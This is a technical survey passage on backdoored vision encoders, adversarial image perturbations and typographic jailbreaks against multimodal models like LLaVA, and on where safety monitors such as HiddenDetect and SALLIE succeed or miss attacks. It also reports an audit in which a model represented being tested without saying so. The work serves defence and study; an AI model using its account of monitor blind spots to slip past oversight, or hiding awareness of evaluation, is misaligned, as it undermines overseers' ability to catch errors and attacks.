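The analysis covers one model with a simple projector. The same pattern may not hold for a resampler, which mixes information from many patches, or for Qwen3-VL, which has separate projectors for its DeepStack features. The method also needs a clean projector for comparison. Someone who downloads a modified LLaVA-1.5 can get the original, but a company that trained its own projector on contaminated data would have no clean version to subtract.

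### Compromised encoders

A backdoored encoder can affect many systems at once, because developers reuse the same few encoders. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, warn that a classifier built on such an encoder may inherit the backdoor even if its own training data are clean. They developed the first detector that works on encoders without a classifier attached, and tested it on more than 400 backdoored encoders. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, describe earlier work in which a multimodal language model that combined a backdoored encoder with an unmodified Vicuna also showed the hidden behaviour in its answers and captions.

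*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, a public dataset of captioned images, and in a popular OpenCLIP model trained on it. Backdoored images have unusually few close neighbours in CLIP's representation, so standard outlier detection methods can find them in the training data.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that users of a finished encoder often lack its parameters, its gradients and a set of images known to be clean. BackdoorIDS needs only the encoder's output and the suspect image. It relies on the observation that an active trigger dominates the encoder's attention, so the rest of the image hardly affects the image vector. Masking ordinary parts of a triggered image should therefore barely change the vector,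 but the vector should change sharply once the mask covers enough of the trigger to deactivate it.

The detector divides the image into 256 squares, covers them one after another in random order and encodes each stage up to three quarters of the way. With $d_{ij}$ as one minus the cosine similarity of the vectors at stages *i* and *j*, it calculates a radius from the first *k* = 5 stages:

$$r=\frac{s}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}$$

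where *s* is a chosen scaling factor. A clustering algorithm then links vectors that lie within this radius of each other. If they form one cluster, the image counts as clean, and if they form several, as triggered. Suppose *s* is 10. A triggered image whose early vectors are 0.001 apart gets a radius of 0.01, and a later jump of 0.2 splits its vectors into two clusters. An ordinary image with early distances of 0.01 gets a radius of 0.1, which is wide enough to link vectors that change gradually.

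Huang and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors on several kinds of backdoor, including in LLaVA-1.5's encoder. The method is slow because it needs about 190 passes through the encoder for each picture. It could also raise false alarms, since a handwritten word can dominate CLIP's image vector without any backdoor, and covering the word might produce the same kind of jump.

Interpretability tools can show where such a backdoor acts. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) used TextSpan to describe the attention heads of a CLIP encoder in words, and found that a trigger changed what the heads in later layers responded to. In a cleanly trained encoder, the descriptions stayed largely the same with and without the trigger. The effects can also be visible after the encoder. According to *TCAP* (2026), triggers in fine-tuned multimodal language models make some attention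 heads focus on the part of the input containing the trigger and neglect the system instructions.

### Small changes to an image's pixels

An attacker who can't change a model may still be able to change the images it receives. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, often too small for people to notice, calculated to mislead a particular network. Researchers usually limit how much any colour value may change. A limit of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A LLaVA-1.5 image has 338,688 colour values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the encoder's output.

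In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B with image perturbations meant to make it write one of six fixed texts, such as a false warning about the stock market. The attack succeeded in all 150 cases (25 images per text), even with perturbations limited to 2/255.

They then fine-tuned CLIP's encoder to resist such changes. With φ as the new encoder, $\phi_0$ as the original and ε as the limit, their method, called FARE, minimises

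$$L(\phi,x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The maximum runs over all permitted versions *z* of an image *x*, so the new encoder must map even the worst of them close to the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image. Since *x* is itself a permitted version, the loss also keeps the vectors of ordinary images close to the old ones. The projector and language model can therefore stay unchanged. The fine-tuning needs no labels and uses about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

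When Schlarmann and colleagues swapped in an encoder trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255, none of the 150 attacks succeeded at that limit. The CIDEr score for COCO captions rose from 3.1 to 40.9 under perturbations designed only to spoil the answers, but fell from 115.5 to 102.4 on ordinary images. These scores are on a scale 100 times that of *ProjLens*. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 0% to 30.5% under attack and fell from 74.5% to 68.3% without one. The training loss is computed on CLIP's image vector, whereas LLaVA reads patch tokens, so the protection evidently extended to those tokens too.

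Because only the encoder changed, this is direct evidence that the weakness is largely in the encoder. Transferred attacks also support this conclusion. OpenFlamingo uses the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA, but it has a different language model and connects it to the encoder by cross-attention. Images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo also lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With an encoder fine-tuned at a limit of 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same images.

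This differs from the result for written words, where LLaVA-1.5 did not benefit from an encoder that resisted them better when used as a classifier. A good encoder should represent a word on a note because the word is real content, whereas a perturbation's effect depends on the encoder reacting strongly to meaningless changes.

### Training encoders on perturbed images from the start

FARE keeps the new encoder close to the old one, which limits how much robustness it can add. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead used large encoders pretrained on web data with perturbed images. They gave each a new projector and trained LLaVA as usual. With perturbations limited to 4/255, their best version scored 76.6 on COCO captions, compared with 35.1 for FARE and 3.6 for the original CLIP. But on ordinary images, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 24.3% on TextVQA, which tests reading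 text in photographs.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) traces much of that loss to a further round of training on ImageNet after the encoders were pretrained on images and captions. The study compared encoders trained with and without this extra round. The attacks in the table use a limit of 8/255 and are stronger than those in some earlier tests.

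| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | COCO, ordinary | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, ordinary | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE, ViT-L | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Robust on ImageNet only, ViT-B | 77.3 | 11.3 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| Robust pretraining, then ImageNet, ViT-H | 106.3 | 43.9 | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| Robust pretraining only, ViT-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |
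| Robust pretraining only, ViT-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |

Comparing the two ViT-H encoders shows that the ImageNet stage roughly halved reading accuracy and made the system less robust. ImageNet's labels name objects, so training on them does little to preserve an encoder's ability to read. The ViT-L encoder in the last row is the same size as the original CLIP, so a larger network can't explain its advantage. All the systems still lose more than half their score under attack.

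Retraining the rest of the system can't replace a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained the projector and language model on perturbed images but kept the original CLIP encoder, the average caption score on ordinary images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy under the strongest attack was zero. With the robust ViT-L encoder, the same training raised accuracy on attacked questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. By contrast, training the language model was enough for the misleading words on RIO-Bench. This difference may be partly due to the tests, because the words on RIO-Bench stay the same after training, whereas the attacker calculates new perturbations for each retrained model.

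Measurements after the projector are consistent with this. With the original CLIP encoder, visual features of an attacked image had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with those of the unaltered image. With the robust encoder and further training on perturbed images, the similarity was about 0.95. With the original encoder, adding random noise to the attacked image before encoding it raised the similarity to 0.71, and LLaVA's answers also recovered. The noise seems to disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. This defence takes little compute and works against attackers who don't know the details of the noise, but it fails against those who can fully adapt to it.

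Adding a robust encoder beside an ordinary one doesn't help much either. In the 2025 study, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and the original CLIP, each with its own projector. Under a somewhat weaker attack, this combined model's caption score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. An attacker only has to mislead one encoder to corrupt part of the backbone's input, so systems that combine encoders for better vision may be vulnerable to attacks on any of them.

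Robust encoders also reduce the effect of images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, but they don't change how the backbone responds to the requests. Schlarmann and colleagues found that, with an unaltered image, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of 40 requests when it used the original CLIP encoder and to 13 when it used the robust encoder FARE. With the strongest perturbations, these counts rose to 36 and 23. They call the test preliminary because better attacks may follow.

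An encoder trained to resist adversarial perturbations can still be vulnerable to ordinary image changes. In *Robust-LLaVA*, going from light to heavy fog lowered the caption score by 14% with CLIP and by 57% with the best robust encoder. Reduced contrast lowered it by 31% and 96%, respectively. The robust encoder did better with JPEG compression and random noise, which resemble the small pixel changes in its training. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), which tests classification, segmentation and question answering under natural variation, found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

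## What monitors on the language model miss, and what monitors on the encoder could add

Suppose a driver photographs a gate and asks a multimodal language model what the sign on it means. The sign, a red disc with a white bar, prohibits entry, but a board beside it reads "PARKING", and the model answers that the sign marks a car park. A monitor with access only to the language backbone could miss this error for any of three reasons.

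A monitor on the language model may miss a misread sign because the distinction never reached the visual tokens. With the board in the picture, a no-entry sign and a parking sign might produce the same tokens, and by the data-processing argument no later monitor could then tell which sign it was. The tokens may instead contain false content that looks ordinary. If they match those of a real parking sign, the backbone describes its input correctly, and its activations need not look abnormal. The evidence may also be somewhere the monitor doesn't read. The tokens at the sign's position might still encode a red disc, while the monitor reads only the last token of the prompt, which already encodes "parking". The tokens might also encode the disc in a form that the monitor's linear probe can't decode.

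The training results on RIO-Bench showed that the evidence usually reaches the backbone when words appear beside an object. Content is more likely to be missing or false when the text fills much of the image, or when an attacker has altered the pixels or the encoder's weights.

### Access to a change and detection of an error

One objection to the argument is that an image can affect the answer only through the language model. If adding the board changes the answer from "no entry" to "parking" while the prompt and decoding stay the same, the visual tokens must also have changed. A monitor on the language model therefore has access to every difference that changes the answer.

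This is correct, but it compares two images, and a deployed monitor receives only one. To flag the driver's photograph, the monitor has to distinguish a misread no-entry sign from a real parking sign. Let *P* be the distribution of visual tokens for no-entry signs that the model misreads as parking signs, and *Q* the distribution for real parking signs. If the two cases are equally common, the total variation distance between *P* and *Q* limits the accuracy of every monitor on the backbone, as it did for dogs facing left and right.

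The objection implies only that the board moved the tokens away from those of an ordinary no-entry sign, not that *P* and *Q* are far apart. If the board moves the tokens in among those of real parking signs, the best accuracy a monitor can reach is close to 50%, even with full access to the change.

The objection also doesn't cover errors in which the answer should have changed but didn't. If the model answers "parking" whichever sign hangs beside the board, its answer stays the same, so no difference has to pass through the backbone.

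A monitor needs access to information about the image and a reference to compare the representation with, such as examples of known attacks, the normal range of harmless inputs or an independent description of the same picture. Moving the monitor to the encoder's output doesn't provide a reference. If the encoder has already represented the no-entry sign as a parking sign, a probe on its patch tokens will also detect a parking sign. If access were all that mattered, the raw pixels would be the best place to monitor, because they determine everything that the encoder and backbone compute from the image.

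### HiddenDetect and the model's own signs of refusal

Two detectors show how well a monitor on the backbone can work with images. Both look for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get harmful answers that a model would normally refuse. One also looks for prompt injections, which are meant to override the instructions of a user or an application.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, use the model's own tendency to refuse as the reference. They collected responses to harmful pairs of images and text, and listed words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". They extended the list with related words that the logit lens returned at the last token of the prompt. Let *r* be a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, set to 1 for the listed words and 0 for the rest. With $z_l$ as the vector of logit-lens scores at layer *l*, the refusal signal is

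$$F_l=\frac{z_l\cdot r}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

HiddenDetect adds up this signal over a range of layers, as the area under a curve, and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose the range using only six safe and six unsafe prompts. It runs from the first to the last layer where the two groups differ more than they do in the final layer, which gave layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6 7B.

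AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with related images, and 0.846 on FigStep, whose images contain harmful requests as typed text. With Qwen-VL, an early model in the Qwen series, it reached 0.910 and 0.764.

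The monitor's performance depends on which layers it reads. In a separate test with a slightly simpler score, the AUROC on FigStep was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 with only the layers outside the selected range. The last result is close to chance, although the evidence was present elsewhere in the backbone. Jiang and colleagues also found that refusal signals peak at later layers when the request comes with an image, and that attacks with later peaks succeed more often.

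A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. Suppose 15% of harmless images score above every attack and the rest score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.85, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 0.1% of harmless images will miss every attack. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, who developed the detector SALLIE, found this problem when they reran HiddenDetect with a strict threshold. HiddenDetect raised no false alarms on 460 harmless images, but it missed all 200 FigStep images and 91% of the prompt injections in images.

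A detector's performance can also vary sharply between attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe, a detector that analyses gradients, on five attacks against LLaVA. Its AUROC was 1.0 on one attack and 0.056 on another, where it nearly always ranked the attacks as safer than the harmless inputs. The paper's own detector had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on all five.

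### SALLIE and its reference set of known attacks

SALLIE compares each new input with stored examples instead of a list of words. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, first described it in April and later revised the paper. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the image and text through the model once, without generating an answer, and record the vector of the last input token at each layer in a chosen range.
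2. At each of these layers, find the *k* stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the new one.
3. Calculate the share of these neighbours that came from attacks.
4. Average the shares over the layers and flag the input if the average reaches a threshold τ.

With $n_l(x)$ as the number of malicious neighbours of input *x* at layer *l*, and $\mathcal{L}$ as the set of layers, SALLIE flags *x* if

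$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\frac{n_l(x)}{k}\ \ge\ \tau$$

The reference set pools text and images, with about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. The researchers chose the settings on a separate validation set of more than 20,000 examples, minimising missed attacks while allowing false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The final test used other datasets. Its 646 visual attacks were 200 FigStep images, 306 prompt injections against agents that operate computers (VPI-Bench), and 140 prompts from the Astra benchmark, which the team typeset as images. The 460 harmless images came from collections of questions about pictures.

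The table gives results for small open models from Microsoft (Phi), Google (Gemma) and Hugging Face (SmolVLM2). In the rows marked "threshold only", the researchers used the same number of neighbours and the same relative layer range for every model, and fitted only the threshold.

| Model | Settings fitted to the model | Visual attacks detected, of 646 | False alarms, of 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | all | 646 | 49 |
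| Phi-3.5 | threshold only | 630 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | all | 457 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | threshold only | 352 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | threshold only | 623 | 3 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | all | 182 | 0 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | threshold only | 147 | 1 |

The settings explain part of the contrast between Phi-3.5 and Gemma 3. With all settings fitted, SALLIE uses 11 neighbours at each of 8 layers in Phi-3.5, 88 in total, with a threshold of 0.06, so about six malicious neighbours trigger an alarm. In Gemma 3 it uses 11 neighbours at each of 17 layers, 187 in total, with a threshold of 0.95, so roughly 178 have to be malicious.

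For Phi-3.5, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.1% on the validation images but 10.7% on the test images, and it reached 37% on one small set of harmless pictures. If one image in 1,000 contained an attack, a rate of 10.7% would give about 107 false alarms for each attack. Even with zero false alarms among 460 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, or eight false alarms for each attack.

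SALLIE's misses on Gemma 3 suggest that a monitor's detection rate depends partly on which tokens it reads. With this model, SALLIE detected 99% of the VPI-Bench attacks but none of the 140 Astra images. A version that averaged the vectors of all input tokens, instead of using only the last one, detected 76% of the Astra images, with false alarms on 1.7% of harmless pictures. The backbone therefore contained evidence of the attacks that the original detector missed. A lower threshold on the last token might also have revealed it, so the position may not be the only cause. Averaging also made the detector useless on text, with false alarms on more than 80% of harmless inputs.

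The test doesn't show how much SALLIE depends on the attacks' appearance. It includes no harmless text in the Astra format, so a detector could score better by flagging every panel in that format. Simple template matching is unlikely because none of the reference images used the format, but harmless panels of the same design would be a better control.

These results show that a monitor on the backbone can recognise images that contain jailbreaks or injected instructions. They give little evidence about whether it would catch the misread sign. "PARKING" isn't an instruction, and the driver's question is ordinary, so the nearest examples in the reference set would probably be harmless questions about photographs. Adding misread signs to that set would help only if the backbone represents them differently from correctly read signs.

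### Weak safety signals when a model gives unsafe help

HiddenDetect depends on the model's response to a request, so it may fail when the model doesn't treat the request as harmful. *Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, November 2026) examined such cases. It paired each of 75 pictures of a situation before, during or after some activity with a question that asks about the scene without stating a harmful goal. Each picture appears in five visual styles, which gives 375 pairs. An automated judge found that eight models gave harmful assistance in 45.6% to 72.3% of cases. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92% of a sample of 50 responses.

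The team then measured HiddenDetect's signal in Qwen3-VL 8B, LLaVA-1.5 13B and InternVL3.5 8B before they began to answer. Across the layers, the signal's profile for these scenes most resembled its profile for an older attack that pairs a harmful request with a related picture. But in the last third of the layers, the scenes' average signal was lower by 0.0021 in Qwen3-VL, 0.0009 in LLaVA and 0.0022 in InternVL3.5. The difference was statistically significant in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 but not in LLaVA.

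A lower average makes detection harder if harmless inputs keep the same scores, but Wu and colleagues don't report a detection rate. All seven types of input they compared came from harmful tasks, so the experiment can't show how much the scenes' scores overlap with those of harmless questions about similar pictures.

The signal also depends on the words the model has already produced. The researchers forced InternVL3.5 to begin its answers with one of two fixed openings. With one opening, the signal after eight tokens was 0.0005 higher for the scenes than for the older attack, and with the other it was 0.0014 lower. A monitor that applied a fixed threshold during generation would partly measure the wording of the answer.

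The misread sign is even harder for HiddenDetect to catch. When a model mistakes a no-entry sign for a parking sign, nothing triggers a refusal, so there is no suppressed refusal to detect.

### Monitors that translate activations into text

A more general monitor could describe the backbone's activations in words, which a person or another model would then check for problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model to do this. One turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the vector. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model represented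 that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

Anthropic now has a stronger reason to develop such tools. In December, Lindsey (2026) noted in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitors that read only a model's output less dependable. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

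Better translation would help most when the evidence is present in a position or form that other monitors miss. For example, a description of the tokens at the gate might mention a red disc that the answer leaves out. Better translation wouldn't help when the activation itself is wrong. If an activation represents a parking sign that isn't in the photograph, an accurate description will still mention the sign, because the training rewards agreement with the activation rather than the photograph.

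### Probes on patch tokens and visual tokens

A probe closer to the image could identify the type of sign from the tokens at the sign's position, and a monitor could compare the result with the model's answer. The probe doesn't always need access to the encoder. *ProjLens* trained its trigger probe on visual tokens, which the backbone also receives, and LLaVA-1.5's projector probably preserves enough information to reconstruct each patch token. A monitor inside the encoder mainly adds access to earlier layers, the class token and the activity of individual attention heads.

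Probes can identify details that a model gets wrong. Chandhok and colleagues found that a probe on the encoder's output identified dog breeds far more accurately than LLaVA-1.5 did. Vectors at that point can also affect the answer, since steering features between the encoder and projector changed what LLaVA described.

However, a probe's own mistakes also cause alarms. Suppose a model reads 99% of ordinary signs correctly and a probe reads 95% correctly, so they disagree on at least 4% of ordinary signs. If one photograph in 1,000 contains a misleading board, and the probe catches every resulting error, only about one alarm in 40 will be due to a board. Such a monitor could still be useful for choosing images to recheck, but not for blocking answers automatically.

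Each probe also covers only one chosen property. A probe for traffic signs wouldn't detect a misread medicine label, so a general monitor would need many probes or a broader comparison.

### A second encoder as a cross-check

A monitor can check an encoder against a second, independent one that doesn't share all its errors. The two encoders' vectors usually lie in different spaces, so the monitor can't compare them directly. Instead, it can use each encoder to label the image from the same list, or find the image's nearest neighbours under each encoder in a shared collection and check whether the two sets overlap. If one encoder places the gate among car parks and the other places it among no-entry signs, the monitor can raise an alarm without establishing which is right.

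The SCAM results allow a rough estimate of how well this could work. When the photographs included a handwritten word, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels chose the object over the word in 33.9% of them, and the CLIPA encoder of similar design did so in 74.8%, so the two disagreed on at least 74.8 − 33.9 = 40.9% of the photographs. With the word covered, they scored 99.2% and 99.6%, so they disagreed on at most 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2%.

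Comparing the two encoders' choices would have flagged at least 62% of the photographs that OpenAI's encoder got wrong (40.9 / 66.1), with few false alarms on the covered ones. This is encouraging, but the test gave both encoders only two options, the right object and the misleading word. A monitor for arbitrary photographs would have to find suitable labels itself, and a longer list would produce more accidental disagreements. The calculation also counts only the encoders' errors as classifiers, and LLaVA-1.5 often answers correctly even when its encoder's image vector favours the misleading word.

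A second encoder helps less when both make the same mistakes. Many encoders learn from similar collections of captioned images, and filtering data with one CLIP model can pass its weaknesses to models trained on that data. An encoder trained without text, such as DINOv2, may be less likely to confuse a written word with an object, but its features can't be labeled by comparing them directly with captions. An attacker who can calculate perturbations for one encoder may also be able to calculate them for both.

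### Extracting the text separately

A text detector can supply the word that a cross-check needs. For the driver's photograph, it would return "PARKING" and its location. A monitor could then detect that the answer repeats a word from the board rather than the sign. It could also blur the board, ask the question again and check whether the answer changes. The monitor would then have the same scene with and without the writing, which is the comparison the access objection depends on having.

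But a changed answer doesn't prove an attack, because the question may be about the writing itself. Even a monitor that receives the question may be unable to distinguish a board that explains the sign from one that misleads the reader.

An ordinary text filter can also check the extracted text and might catch typed requests like those in FigStep. The SALLIE comparison doesn't test this, because its text-only detectors received only the prompt that accompanied each image, not the text inside the image. The comparison does include GPT-4.1 mini as a separate judge, with a warning in its prompt that images may contain text that is part of an attack. Even with this warning, GPT-4.1 mini missed 33% of the FigStep images and 23% of the other visual attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on harmless images.

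### Attention in a text-reading head

The encoder already computes one signal that indicates writing. In their work on Dyslexify, Hufe and colleagues examined head 5 in layer 6 of an OpenCLIP ViT-B encoder, the head with the highest typographic attention score. The class token divides this head's attention between itself and the patches. With $A_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)$ as the share that it pays to itself and $A_t(x)$ as the share that it pays to patch *t*, the signal is

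$$s(x)=\sum_t A_t(x)=1-A_{\mathrm{cls}}(x)$$

The head attended more to the patches when an image contained text. This amount of attention alone separated ImageNet-100 images with added labels from the originals with an AUROC of 0.887. Scores for the labelled images formed one cluster, but scores for the originals formed two. The researchers checked the high-scoring originals and found incidental writing such as watermarks and copyright notices. Some of the apparent errors were therefore correct detections, so the AUROC probably understates how well the head responds to text.

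A linear classifier trained on the same task reached an AUC of 1.0, but it classified many original pictures containing real writing as free of text because it had learned superficial features of the artificial labels. The head with the lower score would probably be a better monitor for street photographs.

This signal takes almost no extra computation, because the encoder computes the attention anyway, and the backbone never receives it. But it detects writing whether or not the writing is deceptive, so it would respond to the board at the gate, a truthful "no entry" notice and a shop name in the background. A monitor could sensibly use it to choose which images get a slower check, such as blurring the text and asking again. Someone would first have to repeat the test on the encoders that multimodal systems use, since LLaVA-1.5 has a larger one that OpenAI trained on different data.

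### Harm that depends on the request

In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder processes the image without the user's question. One person might send a photograph of a gate and ask what its sign means, and another might send the same photograph and ask how to get in without anyone noticing. The encoder's activations are identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only those activations cannot distinguish the two requests.

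If a share π(*x*) of the requests that accompany image *x* is harmful, the highest accuracy that a monitor can reach from the image alone is the average of

$$\max\big(\pi(x),\,1-\pi(x)\big)$$

over all images. If one request in ten about the gate is harmful, a monitor can be right 90% of the time by always letting the picture through, but it then misses every harmful request. Better interpretability of the encoder can't improve on this, because the missing information is in the question.

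Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they tested existing filters on generated scenes paired with questions that didn't state the harmful goal. ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model that classifies images, blocked 21.8% of the scenes. The rate ranged from 13.7% for scenes related to economic harm to 48.3% for those related to malware. Llama Guard 3, which examined only the questions, flagged none of them. Stricter image moderation would stop more of the scenes, but it would also block people who ask harmless questions about similar pictures.

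Judging such cases requires a monitor with access to both the image and the question, such as one on the backbone or a separate model that receives both inputs. Checks on the encoder are better suited to problems that exist whatever the user asks, such as a backdoor trigger, a perturbed image or an encoder that represents the wrong sign.

### Comparing the two placements on the same images

Jiang and colleagues also tested two other detectors, MirrorCheck and CIDER, which they describe as based on denoising. With LLaVA-1.6, MirrorCheck scored 0.860 on MM-SafetyBench and CIDER scored 0.850, compared with 0.997 for HiddenDetect. On FigStep, the scores were 0.725 for MirrorCheck, 0.713 for CIDER and 0.846 for HiddenDetect. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the methods also differ in what they detect. Removing noise may reveal little about an image whose harmful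 request is in clear type.

A fairer test would apply the same type of classifier to the patch tokens, the visual tokens and the last token of the prompt, using the same training images and false-alarm rate. Each scene would need at least three versions, with a misleading word, a harmless word or no word on the board. SCAM already provides photographs with the word present and photographs with it covered. Without the harmless-word version, a monitor could succeed just by detecting text, as the linear classifier on ImageNet-100 did with its artificial labels.

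Such a test should also count the errors that one monitor catches and the other misses. Suppose each monitor misses 30% of misread signs. If their misses are independent, only 9% of misread signs will be missed by both, but if they miss the same signs, the second monitor will catch no additional errors.
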